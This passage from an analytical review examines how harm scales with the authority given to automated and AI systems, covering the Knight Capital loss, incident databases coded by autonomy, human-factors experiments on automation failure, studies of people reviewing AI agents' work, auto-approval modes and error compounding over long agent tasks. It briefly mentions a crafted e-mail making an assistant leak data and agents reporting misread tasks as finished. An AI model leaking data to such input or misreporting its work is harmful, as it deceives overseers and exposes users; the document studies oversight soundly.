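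Power Peg was hand-written code, so it belongs at the first of the five stages, yet it could commit billions of dollars without anyone approving a trade. The case is good evidence that authority to act can be dangerous even in a system with no intelligence, but much weaker evidence for the numbers Srivastava and Sah take from it.

They put the loss at $440 million and write:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

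From this they infer that P(F) was about 0.98 per deployment, or "near-certain failure risk". But the left side of the formula should be an expected loss, averaged over many deployments that mostly lose nothing, and $440 million is the loss from one deployment that failed. If Knight had installed new code 500 times and lost $440 million once, the average loss would be $0.88 million per installation, and the same equation would put P(F) at about 0.2%. We can learn almost nothing about how often deployments fail from a single one chosen because it was a disaster.

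The other two numbers are also wrong for the formula. The 0.9 is the value of A, but the formula needs the propagation probability, which Srivastava and Sah describe as near 1 in this case. The $500 million is an "estimated maximum exposure", but the formula needs average severity. With the SEC's figure of $460 million for the loss, the equation gives a P(F) of 1.02, which is impossible for a probability.

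Srivastava and Sah then estimate what better precautions would have saved. For a kill switch with a five-minute trigger, plus human approval of unusual orders, they assume a propagation probability of 0.15 and get an expected loss of about $74 million. For better testing, they assume a P(F) of 0.1 and get an expected loss of $45 million. They conclude that Knight should have shifted resources from model accuracy towards deployment controls, but by their figures testing saves more. They would need the cost of each precaution to determine where the resources should have gone.

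The kill switch would also have acted on a different term of the formula, reducing severity while leaving the propagation probability at 1. Knight's router was sending bad trades from the opening, so a switch that acted five minutes later would have limited the harm without preventing it. If losses had built up evenly, they would have come to about $51 million by then. Knight had made an earlier error in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally generated live quotes from test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Both errors reached the market, but the later one cost about 60 times as much. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

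### A ratio from 203 incidents

*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, a companion study listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026, applies the same formula to real incidents. It uses keywords to classify 203 financial incidents from 1998 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems. The conditional probability of harm was 5.76 times as high in the high-automation group as in the human-supervised group (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 8.37). The p-value is 0.015, meaning that if automation made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 1.5% of the time.

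This is a direct attempt to estimate how the propagation probability changes with automation, and the direction of the result is plausible. But estimating that probability requires a count of all failures, including the harmless ones, and an incident database is a poor source for those. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the same records, says the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm. Harmless failures, such as an absurd credit score that a loan officer notices and corrects, also don't get news coverage.

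Selective reporting can create an apparent difference in harm rates where none exists. Suppose that supervised and automated systems each fail 1,000 times and cause harm in 50 of those cases. The press reports every harmful failure, but only 10% of the harmless failures of supervised systems and 2% of those of automated systems. The database then holds 145 supervised incidents, of which 34% are harmful, and 69 automated ones, of which 72% are harmful. Automation appears to double the chance that a failure causes harm. The bias could equally run the other way. If reviewers correct most mistakes without reporting them, most of the failures missing from the database will be harmless ones from supervised systems, and supervision will look worse than it is.

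A harm rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio of 5.76 means that the supervised group's rate is at most about 17%. The study therefore counts at least about 83% of supervised incidents as harmless, even though the database exists to record harm. It may define harm narrowly, for example as a documented financial loss, or its keywords may miss a lot of harm.

Measuring automation and harm by keywords can also produce some association between them even if the systems are equally dangerous. Spectacular failures get long news reports, and a longer report is more likely to include both a word that signals automation and a word that signals harm.

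The abstract gives the ratio but not the number of incidents in each group, and a few cases could change the ratio a great deal. In an invented split where 1 of 25 supervised incidents and 41 of 178 automated ones were harmful, the ratio is 5.76. Reclassifying one more supervised incident as harmful would reduce it to 2.88. The reported confidence interval is also odd. The estimate is 3.8 times the lower limit, but the upper limit is only 1.5 times the estimate. With few harmful cases in the supervised group, one would expect the upper limit to be proportionally farther from the estimate than the lower limit is.

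Even a perfect estimate of this ratio couldn't show that risk is convex in automation, because the study compares only two groups.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Another possibility is that some third factor makes systems both more automated and more harmful. In finance, the line of business is a likely one. Trading software usually acts alone and its losses show up in dollars the same day, while a lending model often advises a loan officer, and applicants it scores wrongly may never find out. Trading incidents would then look more automated and more harmful than lending incidents even if authority to act had no effect on harm.

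An E-value is a measure of how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association entirely. Suppose that the factor is associated with automation by a risk ratio of x, and with harm by the same ratio. The largest spurious ratio it can produce is x²/(2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving for x gives the formula that Srivastava and Sah recommend:

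E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 5.76, the E-value is 5.76 + √27.4, or about 11. To account for the whole estimate, a hidden factor would have to be associated with both automation and harm by a factor of about 11 each, which seems unlikely. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.53, the E-value is about 2.4. It wouldn't be surprising if trading incidents were 2.4 times as likely as other financial incidents to involve high automation, and 2.4 times as likely to have a recorded loss. However, the companion study repeated its analysis with some domains left out and describes the result as robust, which is somewhat reassuring.

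E-values only address hidden common causes, so an E-value of 11 doesn't rule out errors from selective reporting or bad keywords, which seem to be the larger problems here.

The companion study also calculates bounds for unreported incidents without assuming anything about the missing cases. Suppose that 10 of 100 known supervised failures were harmful and that another 100 went unreported. The true harm rate is between 5%, if all the unreported failures were harmless, and 55%, if all were harmful. If 50 of 100 known automated failures were harmful and another 100 went unreported, the true rate for automated failures is between 25% and 75%. The two ranges overlap, so these data couldn't show which kind of system is more dangerous. Analysts can narrow the bounds only by assuming something about the missing cases.

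### Other incident records coded by autonomy

The AI Incident Database has an optional taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that sorts systems into three levels of automation. The system either acts with no simultaneous oversight, acts while a person watches and can override it, or makes suggestions that a person chooses to follow. So Srivastava and Sah aren't quite right that most incident taxonomies, including the database's, have no field for the level of automation at the time of failure. But CSET applied its taxonomy to fewer than 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. *The Law of Stop* also tags how autonomous the system was in each of its 1,400 incidents.

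A newer catalogue shows how easily harm can appear to rise with autonomy in such data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. It separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrations, such as a researcher showing that a crafted e-mail can make an assistant leak data. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy. The second column of figures covers the full catalogue and adjusts for how each event came to light.

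| Autonomy of the system | Realised harm, generative systems that acted | Realised harm, full catalogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 45% |

Without adjustment, fully autonomous systems have nearly seven times the harm share of assistants, a larger ratio than the 5.76 in the financial study. But Kumar and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that autonomy causes the difference. Security researchers look for weaknesses in assistants and copilots and publish them before anyone gets hurt. Only 5 of the 285 records from research demonstrations or responsible vulnerability disclosures involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. Among the generative systems that acted, the approval-gated group has only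 two records of such attacks or failures, while the fully autonomous group has 33.

The adjusted column shows the shares each level would have if all levels had the same mix of sources. The gradient more or less disappears. This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, because if autonomous agents cause more harm, more of their records will come from harm in the field, and adjusting for source will hide part of the effect. Kumar and colleagues present the breakdown by source as a diagnosis of what the catalogue contains, not as a causal correction.

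The same registry can also produce the opposite result. When a person acted on an AI system's output, 86% of the records involved realised harm, compared with 33% when the agent acted. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the dangers of advice and action, because bad advice probably enters the registry only after somebody has followed it and been harmed, while an agent's failure can enter because a researcher tricked it in a test.

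In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used incident records for a more suitable purpose, identifying the kinds of breakdown that occur between people and agents. They hand-coded 695 incidents and sorted them into low autonomy, where a person is involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. They wanted finer distinctions, such as whether the agent needed approval, but incident reports rarely record these consistently. This is a serious obstacle to plotting risk against several levels of authority from public reports.

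All 12 of the failure modes Wang and colleagues describe occurred at both low and high autonomy. Gipiškis and colleagues claim that more autonomous systems have all the old risks and some new ones, but in these records, at least, greater autonomy didn't add a kind of failure. It changed the form each failure took, how far it reached and whether anyone could undo it. In some high-autonomy incidents, the harm reached people who had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues draw no inference about risk from the number of incidents in each group. But their descriptions suggest, as Knight does, that authority affects severity, which Srivastava and Sah hold constant in their gradient.

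Larger samples are becoming easier to code. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,001 incidents from three databases and used a language model to label each one for properties such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm. On 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with a human coder's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The same method could presumably also label autonomy wherever the reports describe it. A larger sample doesn't correct for selection, though. More than two-thirds of the incidents come from an OECD monitor that groups news reports. Of the 1,901 incidents matched to companies' financial filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

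### Data that could measure the propagation probability

Srivastava and Sah say a credible test of their formula would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. They calculate that this would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm. They want experts to code the level of automation, with a kappa above 0.75, and they reject keyword methods. The test would also need the size of each loss and exposure data on the deployments from which the incidents come. The companion study falls short on sample size, coding and exposure.

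An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the example of self-driving vehicles in the United States, where an industry group estimated total mileage at 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the loan decisions or trades that AI systems make without review.

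Estimating the propagation probability requires knowing how many failures people caught, and that figure is missing. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, but Srivastava and Sah note that healthcare AI and content moderation have nothing as standardised. Developers and operators could fill some of the gap from their own logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly contain high-level information from news articles, while developers have documentation, access to the system and knowledge of the tools it can use. A lender that recorded every decision its reviewers overturned, and later audited a sample of the rest, could estimate its propagation probability without a public database.

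Even reliable rates would not establish cause and effect as long as operators choose the level of automation themselves. Srivastava and Sah therefore suggest natural experiments, in which something other than the operators' choice changes that level.

Laws that take effect at different times in different places are one source of evidence. Suppose one country starts to require human review of credit decisions, and harmful errors there fall from 8 to 5 per 100,000 decisions. Over the same period, they fall from 7 to 6 in a neighbouring country without the rule. The difference-in-differences estimate of the rule's effect is a reduction of 2 per 100,000, since errors would presumably have fallen by 1 anyway. The estimate is valid only if the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. It would also be misleading if the new law made banks report their errors, because recorded harm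 would then rise just as review began.

Another approach, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If people must review every payment above $10,000, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should be alike in nearly everything except review, so a difference in harm between them is probably due to review. The estimate applies only to payments near the cut-off, and fraudsters who know the rule may stay just below it. Srivastava and Sah suggest that the tiers of the European Union's AI Act could serve as such a cut-off. This looks difficult, because the tiers depend largely on what a system is for, and a credit-scoring system has no close equivalent in another tier to compare it with.

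Their remaining suggestion is to use the arrival of cloud machine-learning services in a country as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects harm only by changing the level of automation. This seems the weakest of their ideas, because these services would also change which models firms use and how often those models fail.

One study of American banks already has several of these features. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) used confidential loss records that 36 large bank holding companies must submit to the Federal Reserve. The records give the size of each loss above a reporting threshold, whether or not the press covered it. Dividing the losses by the bank's total assets gives a measure of exposure. They measured investment in AI by the share of a bank's American employees with AI skills.

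A bank with one standard deviation more AI investment had 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank in the sample. The result held with an instrumental variable based on banks' past hiring from universities with a strong history in AI research. Those universities had trained more AI graduates in recent years, so banks that had long hired from them could recruit AI staff more easily. Rare, severe losses also became more frequent. The effect was stronger at banks with weak risk management, as one would expect if controls stop failures from turning into losses.

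But McLemore and Mihov measure how much a bank invests in AI, not what it lets AI do. A bank whose models only advise analysts could have more AI staff than one whose models approve loans on their own. The types of loss also don't clearly link the losses to how much authority the AI had. Losses from external fraud, problems with clients and products, and system failures rose with AI investment. McLemore and Mihov found no significant relation for the category that covers errors in processing transactions, where one might expect unreviewed mistakes to appear.

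## What happens when people stop choosing the action

Experiments can separate the effect of a system's authority from the effects of its other features, which incident records and bank losses can't do. For decades, human-factors researchers have given people simulated cockpits, control rooms and robot arms, varied how much of the job the machine does, and then made the machine fail. These experiments are directly relevant to the propagation probability, because many failures cause harm only if nobody notices them and steps in.

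### The out-of-the-loop problem

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, yet leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching for failures and taking over when one occurs, and both get harder as the machine improves.

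Monitoring suffers first. Suppose an agent proposes fixes to a company's network, and one in 1,000 is wrong. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each fix will work about 33 hours for each error she finds. Skipping some checks is not irrational, and on most days when she does, nothing bad will happen.

People who stop choosing the action lose track of what state the system is in. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing the current state, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who do a job by hand pick this up as they work. An analyst who isolates machines herself knows which ones are off the network, but if an agent isolated and restored forty of them overnight, she has to use a log to work out what happened.

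An operator who only monitors the automation also loses practice over months or years. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator may become inexperienced this way. The cases that still reach the operator are likely to be difficult, since the automation handles the rest.

When the automation fails, the operator has to notice, work out the state of the system and act with rusty skills, often within minutes. Knight Capital's technicians misread the fault in their router and made the losses worse.

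People who stop choosing the action can lose awareness of the situation and get out of practice, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it in 1995 with a car-navigation task, in which an expert system took over varying amounts of the decision and then stopped working. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and recovered more slowly. The experiment is better evidence for the loss of awareness than for the loss of practice, because a laboratory session can't show skills decaying over years.

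A related problem, automation bias, arises while the machine is still running. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice without checking it. These errors can weaken human review even when a person formally makes every decision.

### Eighteen experiments on degree of automation

The main attempt to combine the experimental evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It found that more automation improves performance while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder, and defended their analysis six years later in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

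Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more of a given function or also takes on a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis converted their results to ranks. If two systems differed significantly in performance, the better one got the higher rank. Otherwise, they tied.

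It then calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment, which measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of systems, one checks whether the more automated system also ranks higher on performance. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is +1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and performance after a failure gets worse with each increase in automation. All three pairs of systems are in opposite order in the two rankings, so tau is −1. If the two more automated systems perform equally well after a failure, only two pairs are in opposite order, and the usual correction for ties gives −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

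| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first result is the most consistent: only one of 16 experiments found the opposite. Performance after failure fell with automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, changed little or not at all in three, and improved in one. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect, and two found an improvement, perhaps because automation sometimes frees people to look at the whole situation.

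The mean of −0.34 indicates that performance after failure tends to fall as automation increases, but none of these figures measures the size of an effect. In an experiment with only two systems, any significant difference produces a tau of +1 or −1, whether people took two seconds longer to recover or lost control altogether. A small experiment may also score 0 because it had too few participants to detect a real difference.

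The meta-analysis also doesn't show that more automation raises total risk, which depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a system that advises causes 4 harms per 1,000 tasks when it works and 100 per 1,000 when it fails, while a system that acts causes 1 and 300. If both fail equally often, the system that acts is safer overall when it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of tasks, and more dangerous above that. Operators therefore have a reason to keep automating as failures become rarer, even though each remaining failure is more likely to do harm.

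### Evidence for a jump

Six of the 18 experiments compared systems that advise with systems that act. In this group, mean tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. The figure for failure is far more negative than the overall −0.34 and is the closest that experiments come to showing a jump in risk when automation moves from advising to acting.

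A plausible explanation comes from memory research, which has found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Operators who choose each action may likewise stay more aware of what the system is doing than those who see the choice already made. If so, a machine can do much of the analysis without greatly reducing the operator's awareness, as long as the operator still has to decide how to act on it.

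However, the −0.90 comes from far fewer than six experiments. According to the meta-analysis's own table, only two of the six measured performance after a failure. One, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in 2011, has a tau of −1. The other, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in 2012, has a tau of −0.816. Their mean is −0.908, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. (The figure for working automation matches less well, since the six values in the table average +0.74, not +0.68.)

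The same three researchers ran both experiments behind the apparent jump, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Two results from one group are a weak basis for a general rule, although nothing suggests that they did the experiments badly. The analysis was also post hoc, meaning that the researchers saw the results before looking for factors that might explain the pattern.

The other seven experiments that measured performance after a failure have a mean tau of −0.17, which is too small and too variable to distinguish from zero (t = −1.2). Automation may do little damage until it takes over the choice of action, as the meta-analysis suggests, or two strong results may have happened to fall in the group that crosses that boundary. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris slightly favours the second explanation, because its tau is −0.84 even though the meta-analysis doesn't count it as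 crossing the boundary.

Tau uses only ranks, so even a value of −1 in every experiment wouldn't show that this step is larger than the others. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from ranks whether the trade-off is linear. They also conclude that every increase in automation seems to do some harm after a failure, which would mean that the harm grows throughout, and faster at this step, rather than starting here.

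In the experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release. This fits the idea that making the final choice keeps people engaged, although the experiment measured alertness rather than recovery from a failure.

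Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants control a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views or controlled the arm's path. The path control failed in some trials, and a separate hazard-avoidance system failed in others. Automation at later stages improved performance while it was reliable but severely harmed it when it failed. The paper probably reports an experiment that the meta-analysis already includes in unpublished form, so it shouldn't count as independent support. But the meta-analysis has no entry for this experiment under performance after failure, so the published finding does provide some evidence beyond the −0.34.

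### Professionals in realistic work

Most participants in these experiments were students who had learned the task just for the experiment. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the results apply to trained staff doing complex work. Their paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, lists the four experiments that used anyone other than students and adds a nuclear study of their own. A dash means the paper lists no result.

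| Participants | Performance while automation works | Performance after it fails | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | +1 |

They conclude that there is little evidence for a predictive model of automation's effects in complex work. The table supports this conclusion, since even the benefit of working automation appears in only one row. But the table contains only one result on what happens after a failure, the zero for air traffic controllers. That result can't show that the harmful effect disappears among professionals, because hardly anyone has looked for it.

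Several of these experiments were also very small. The first had six participants, and the second had three in each condition. The meta-analysis counts any difference that isn't statistically significant as zero, so small samples alone can produce a column of zeros.

Jamieson and Skraaning ran a more ambitious study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. A computerised system helped them carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, with one manual condition and three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and performance in handling failures didn't change significantly.

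Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections. The most important is that the failures occurred outside the automation. A relief valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working properly. One would expect a system that helps crews manage faults to be useful when a fault occurs, so the result doesn't show what happens when the system itself gives wrong instructions or stops.

This objection seems right for judging agents. The relevant danger is that an agent isolates the wrong server, not that a server breaks while the agent works correctly. There is a sign of the difficulty in Jamieson and Skraaning's own table, which lists the nuclear operators' result under performance while the automation works, whereas the 2019 paper treats it as performance under failure.

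They also object to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, crews rated which of the plant's parameters were important. But to take over, an operator needs to know whether a valve is open, and can rate the valve's position as important without knowing that. Crews had also had time to work out what had gone wrong before they gave their ratings.

The third objection concerns the operators' own reports. Operators rated themselves as more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed. Wickens and colleagues think the judgement of experienced operators deserves more weight. The ratings may be an early sign of a problem that four scenarios were too few to reveal, but people can also feel out of touch with a system and still handle it well.

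Fourth, only eight crews took part. In a simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions, the average difference would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the study could easily miss a smaller but still dangerous effect. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the crews can hardly have been surprised after the first one, and surprise is a large part of what makes a real failure hard to handle.

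The last objection is that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. This matters less here because performance after a failure is of interest on its own.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still warn designers that there is no good evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in realistic settings, and call its applicability there an open question. Both sides therefore agree that evidence is missing, and they disagree mainly about who has to produce it.

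The effect might be weaker among professionals, for two good reasons. First, most automation failures in laboratory studies occur at random, so participants can learn only how often the machine fails. A pilot or plant operator can learn the circumstances in which it fails and pay more attention when they arise. Second, professionals train for rare failures, which should slow the loss of skill. However, Wickens and colleagues note that aviation accident reports often identify lost situation awareness as a possible cause. Such reports show that the problem occurs among professionals, but not that it becomes more common as automation increases.

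Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly to ranking automated systems by level. They cite a report for the American aviation regulator, the FAA, which found that several airlines had defined levels of automation for their pilots and later abandoned them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management system on and off in different combinations, which can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

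David Kaber, a human-factors researcher whose position paper prompted their article, agrees that the results of individual experiments conflict. By their account, he wants finer-grained models but would keep the levels until then because they are convenient and designers have nothing better. That may be a fair reason to use the levels as a rough guide to design.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

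The people who supervise AI agents are often more like the students in the laboratory than like licensed nuclear operators. Many have no training in the task, and nobody tests them on simulated failures each year. The objection about professionals is therefore weaker for an office worker with a new agent than for a control room operator.

But agents also fail differently from the machines in the older experiments. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot knows that it has stopped. An agent that misreads a request usually carries on and reports that it has finished. The person then has to find a mistake in work that looks complete, so automation bias is more relevant than the ability to resume manual control.

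*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how well people check the work of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. The existing display showed a long list of the agent's steps interspersed with summaries, and participants using it missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

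Faster checking at the same accuracy is useful if review time is scarce. The added confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels surer without being right more often may be less inclined to ask for a second opinion, or more willing to let the agent do something consequential. The studies also found that people's standards for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked, so some missed errors may have come from an unclear task rather than inattention.

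Software developers seem to have similar trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter long tasks, describes a controlled experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed faults that produced no visible error. They reportedly missed these faults because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. If so, telling reviewers to be more careful won't help much, because they were already running checks, but ones that faulty code could pass.

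Whether people keep reviewing at all is a separate matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking, an option that some users call "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". The alternative can be hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 reports the request itself was uninformative. (At least six reports must involve both problems, since the two counts add up to 111.)

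Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an uninformative request. A typical prompt shows the command the agent will run, but not what the command will do to the user's files. The paper gives the example of a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the user would have to open and understand the file to know what that code does.

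These reports show that approval becomes routine for some users, and that files are damaged or lost as a result. They don't show how much risk automatic approval adds. If it accounts for 28% of both the reports and all sessions, the reports give no sign that it is more dangerous than approving each step. Actual use may be close to that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But those figures cover one product, and people may use automatic approval mainly for tasks they consider safe. The 290 reports, like other incident records, probably also omit most of the harmful commands that users rejected.

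Automatic approval raises a system's actual level of authority. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that waits for approval is at level 5, but when its user turns off approval requests, it moves to level 7 or above with no change to the model or its tools. Suppose that users catch 60% of harmful actions when they review them, and turn review off in half of their sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session, users catch only 30% overall. An evaluation that measured the 60% with attentive volunteers would give a propagation probability of 40%, when in use it is 70%.

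None of these studies reports a catch rate that could replace the 85% Srivastava and Sah assumed for loan reviewers in their formula. They also don't compare people who choose the action with people who approve an agent's choice or only watch, so they can't test for a jump when people stop choosing. An experimenter could measure the catch rate and make this comparison by planting known errors in an agent's work and randomly assigning people to the three roles. The errors would have to be rare, because participants who meet one every few minutes will stay far more alert than someone whose agent is wrong once a week.

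## How long action sequences, tools and interacting agents add risk

A reviewer's catch rate matters more when an agent does a lot between reviews. An agent that takes 100 actions has more chances to go wrong than one that takes 10. It may also have access to more things it could damage and to other agents it could mislead. Actions and agents are easier to study than the five stages of automation because anyone can count them, so it makes sense to ask whether each additional action or agent adds more harm than the last.

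### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, whatever happened at earlier steps. The chance that it makes at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, this chance is 1% for one step, 9.6% for 10 steps and 63.4% for 100. Each step adds less than the one before, from 1 percentage point for the first to 0.37 for the hundredth, because the agent is increasingly likely to have made an error already.

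If one error ruins a task and further errors make it no worse, then harm is not convex in the number of steps. Expected loss can still be convex if an undetected error keeps doing damage. For example, an agent that processes invoices might pick up a wrong exchange rate and apply it to every later invoice. An error at step i then does damage at each of the n − i steps that follow. If each damaged step costs s, the expected loss over n steps is:

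e × s × n(n − 1)/2

With e = 0.001 and s = $100, the expected loss is $4.50 for 10 steps and $495 for 100 steps, or 110 times as much.

Regular review removes most of this loss. If someone checks the work after every 10 steps and catches every error, the loss over 100 steps is ten times $4.50, or $45. The loss then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Imperfect review can also work well, depending on why the reviewer misses errors. If she has a 60% chance of catching each error at every check, including errors she missed before, the expected loss is about $101. If she always catches 60% of errors but can never recognise the other 40%, the expected loss is about $225, and the curve is convex again because those errors persist to the end. The people who oversaw a coding agent with generic checks, which faulty code could pass, were probably closer to the second case.

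Both formulas assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never corrects itself. The second also assumes that the damage per step stays the same, which can't continue forever because, for example, a company can't lose more on its invoices than they are worth.

### How agents fail over long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the length of task an agent can complete. If the agent's accuracy per step is p, its chance of a flawless run falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks.

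They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave language models a list that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

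To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the model could see. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. One error therefore made the next more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant, that would be about one error in 9,750 additions.

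If the error rate rises during a task, each added step can, for a while, raise the chance of at least one error by more than the step before it did. If the rate is 0.01% at the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points at each step, the chance is about 0.5% for 10 steps and 40% for 100. With a constant rate, taking ten times as many steps raises the chance at most tenfold.

It is less clear whether the rate rises or falls in realistic work. The research organisation METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks that take people different amounts of time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. If so, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at 80% of tasks about a third as long.

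Ord changed his mind in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the failure rate falls as a task continues. He also warned that two curves that fit about equally well can differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs that reliability.

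But METR's data compare different tasks, not different moments in the same task. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy and the agent fails at a constant 1% a minute, and half are hard and it fails at a constant 10%. For very short tasks, the average rate is 5.5% a minute. The agent completes almost none of the long, hard tasks, so the failure rate inferred from the curve falls towards 1% as tasks get longer, even though the rate within each task is constant.

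Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates by task length can't rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks, and proposes running each task twice. Two runs of a 30-minute task involve as much work as one run of a 60-minute task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should succeed on both 30-minute runs as often as it succeeds on a single 60-minute run. If the rate rises, it should succeed on both shorter runs more often, because neither reaches the later minutes, when failure is more likely.

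In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. In an older release of the data, the five most capable models all showed a rising rate in runs started at different times. In a newer release, three of five did. But none of ten did when Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and used only those that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If they are harder in other ways, the rate may only appear to rise. The evidence for a rising rate is therefore weak, but so is the earlier evidence for a falling one.

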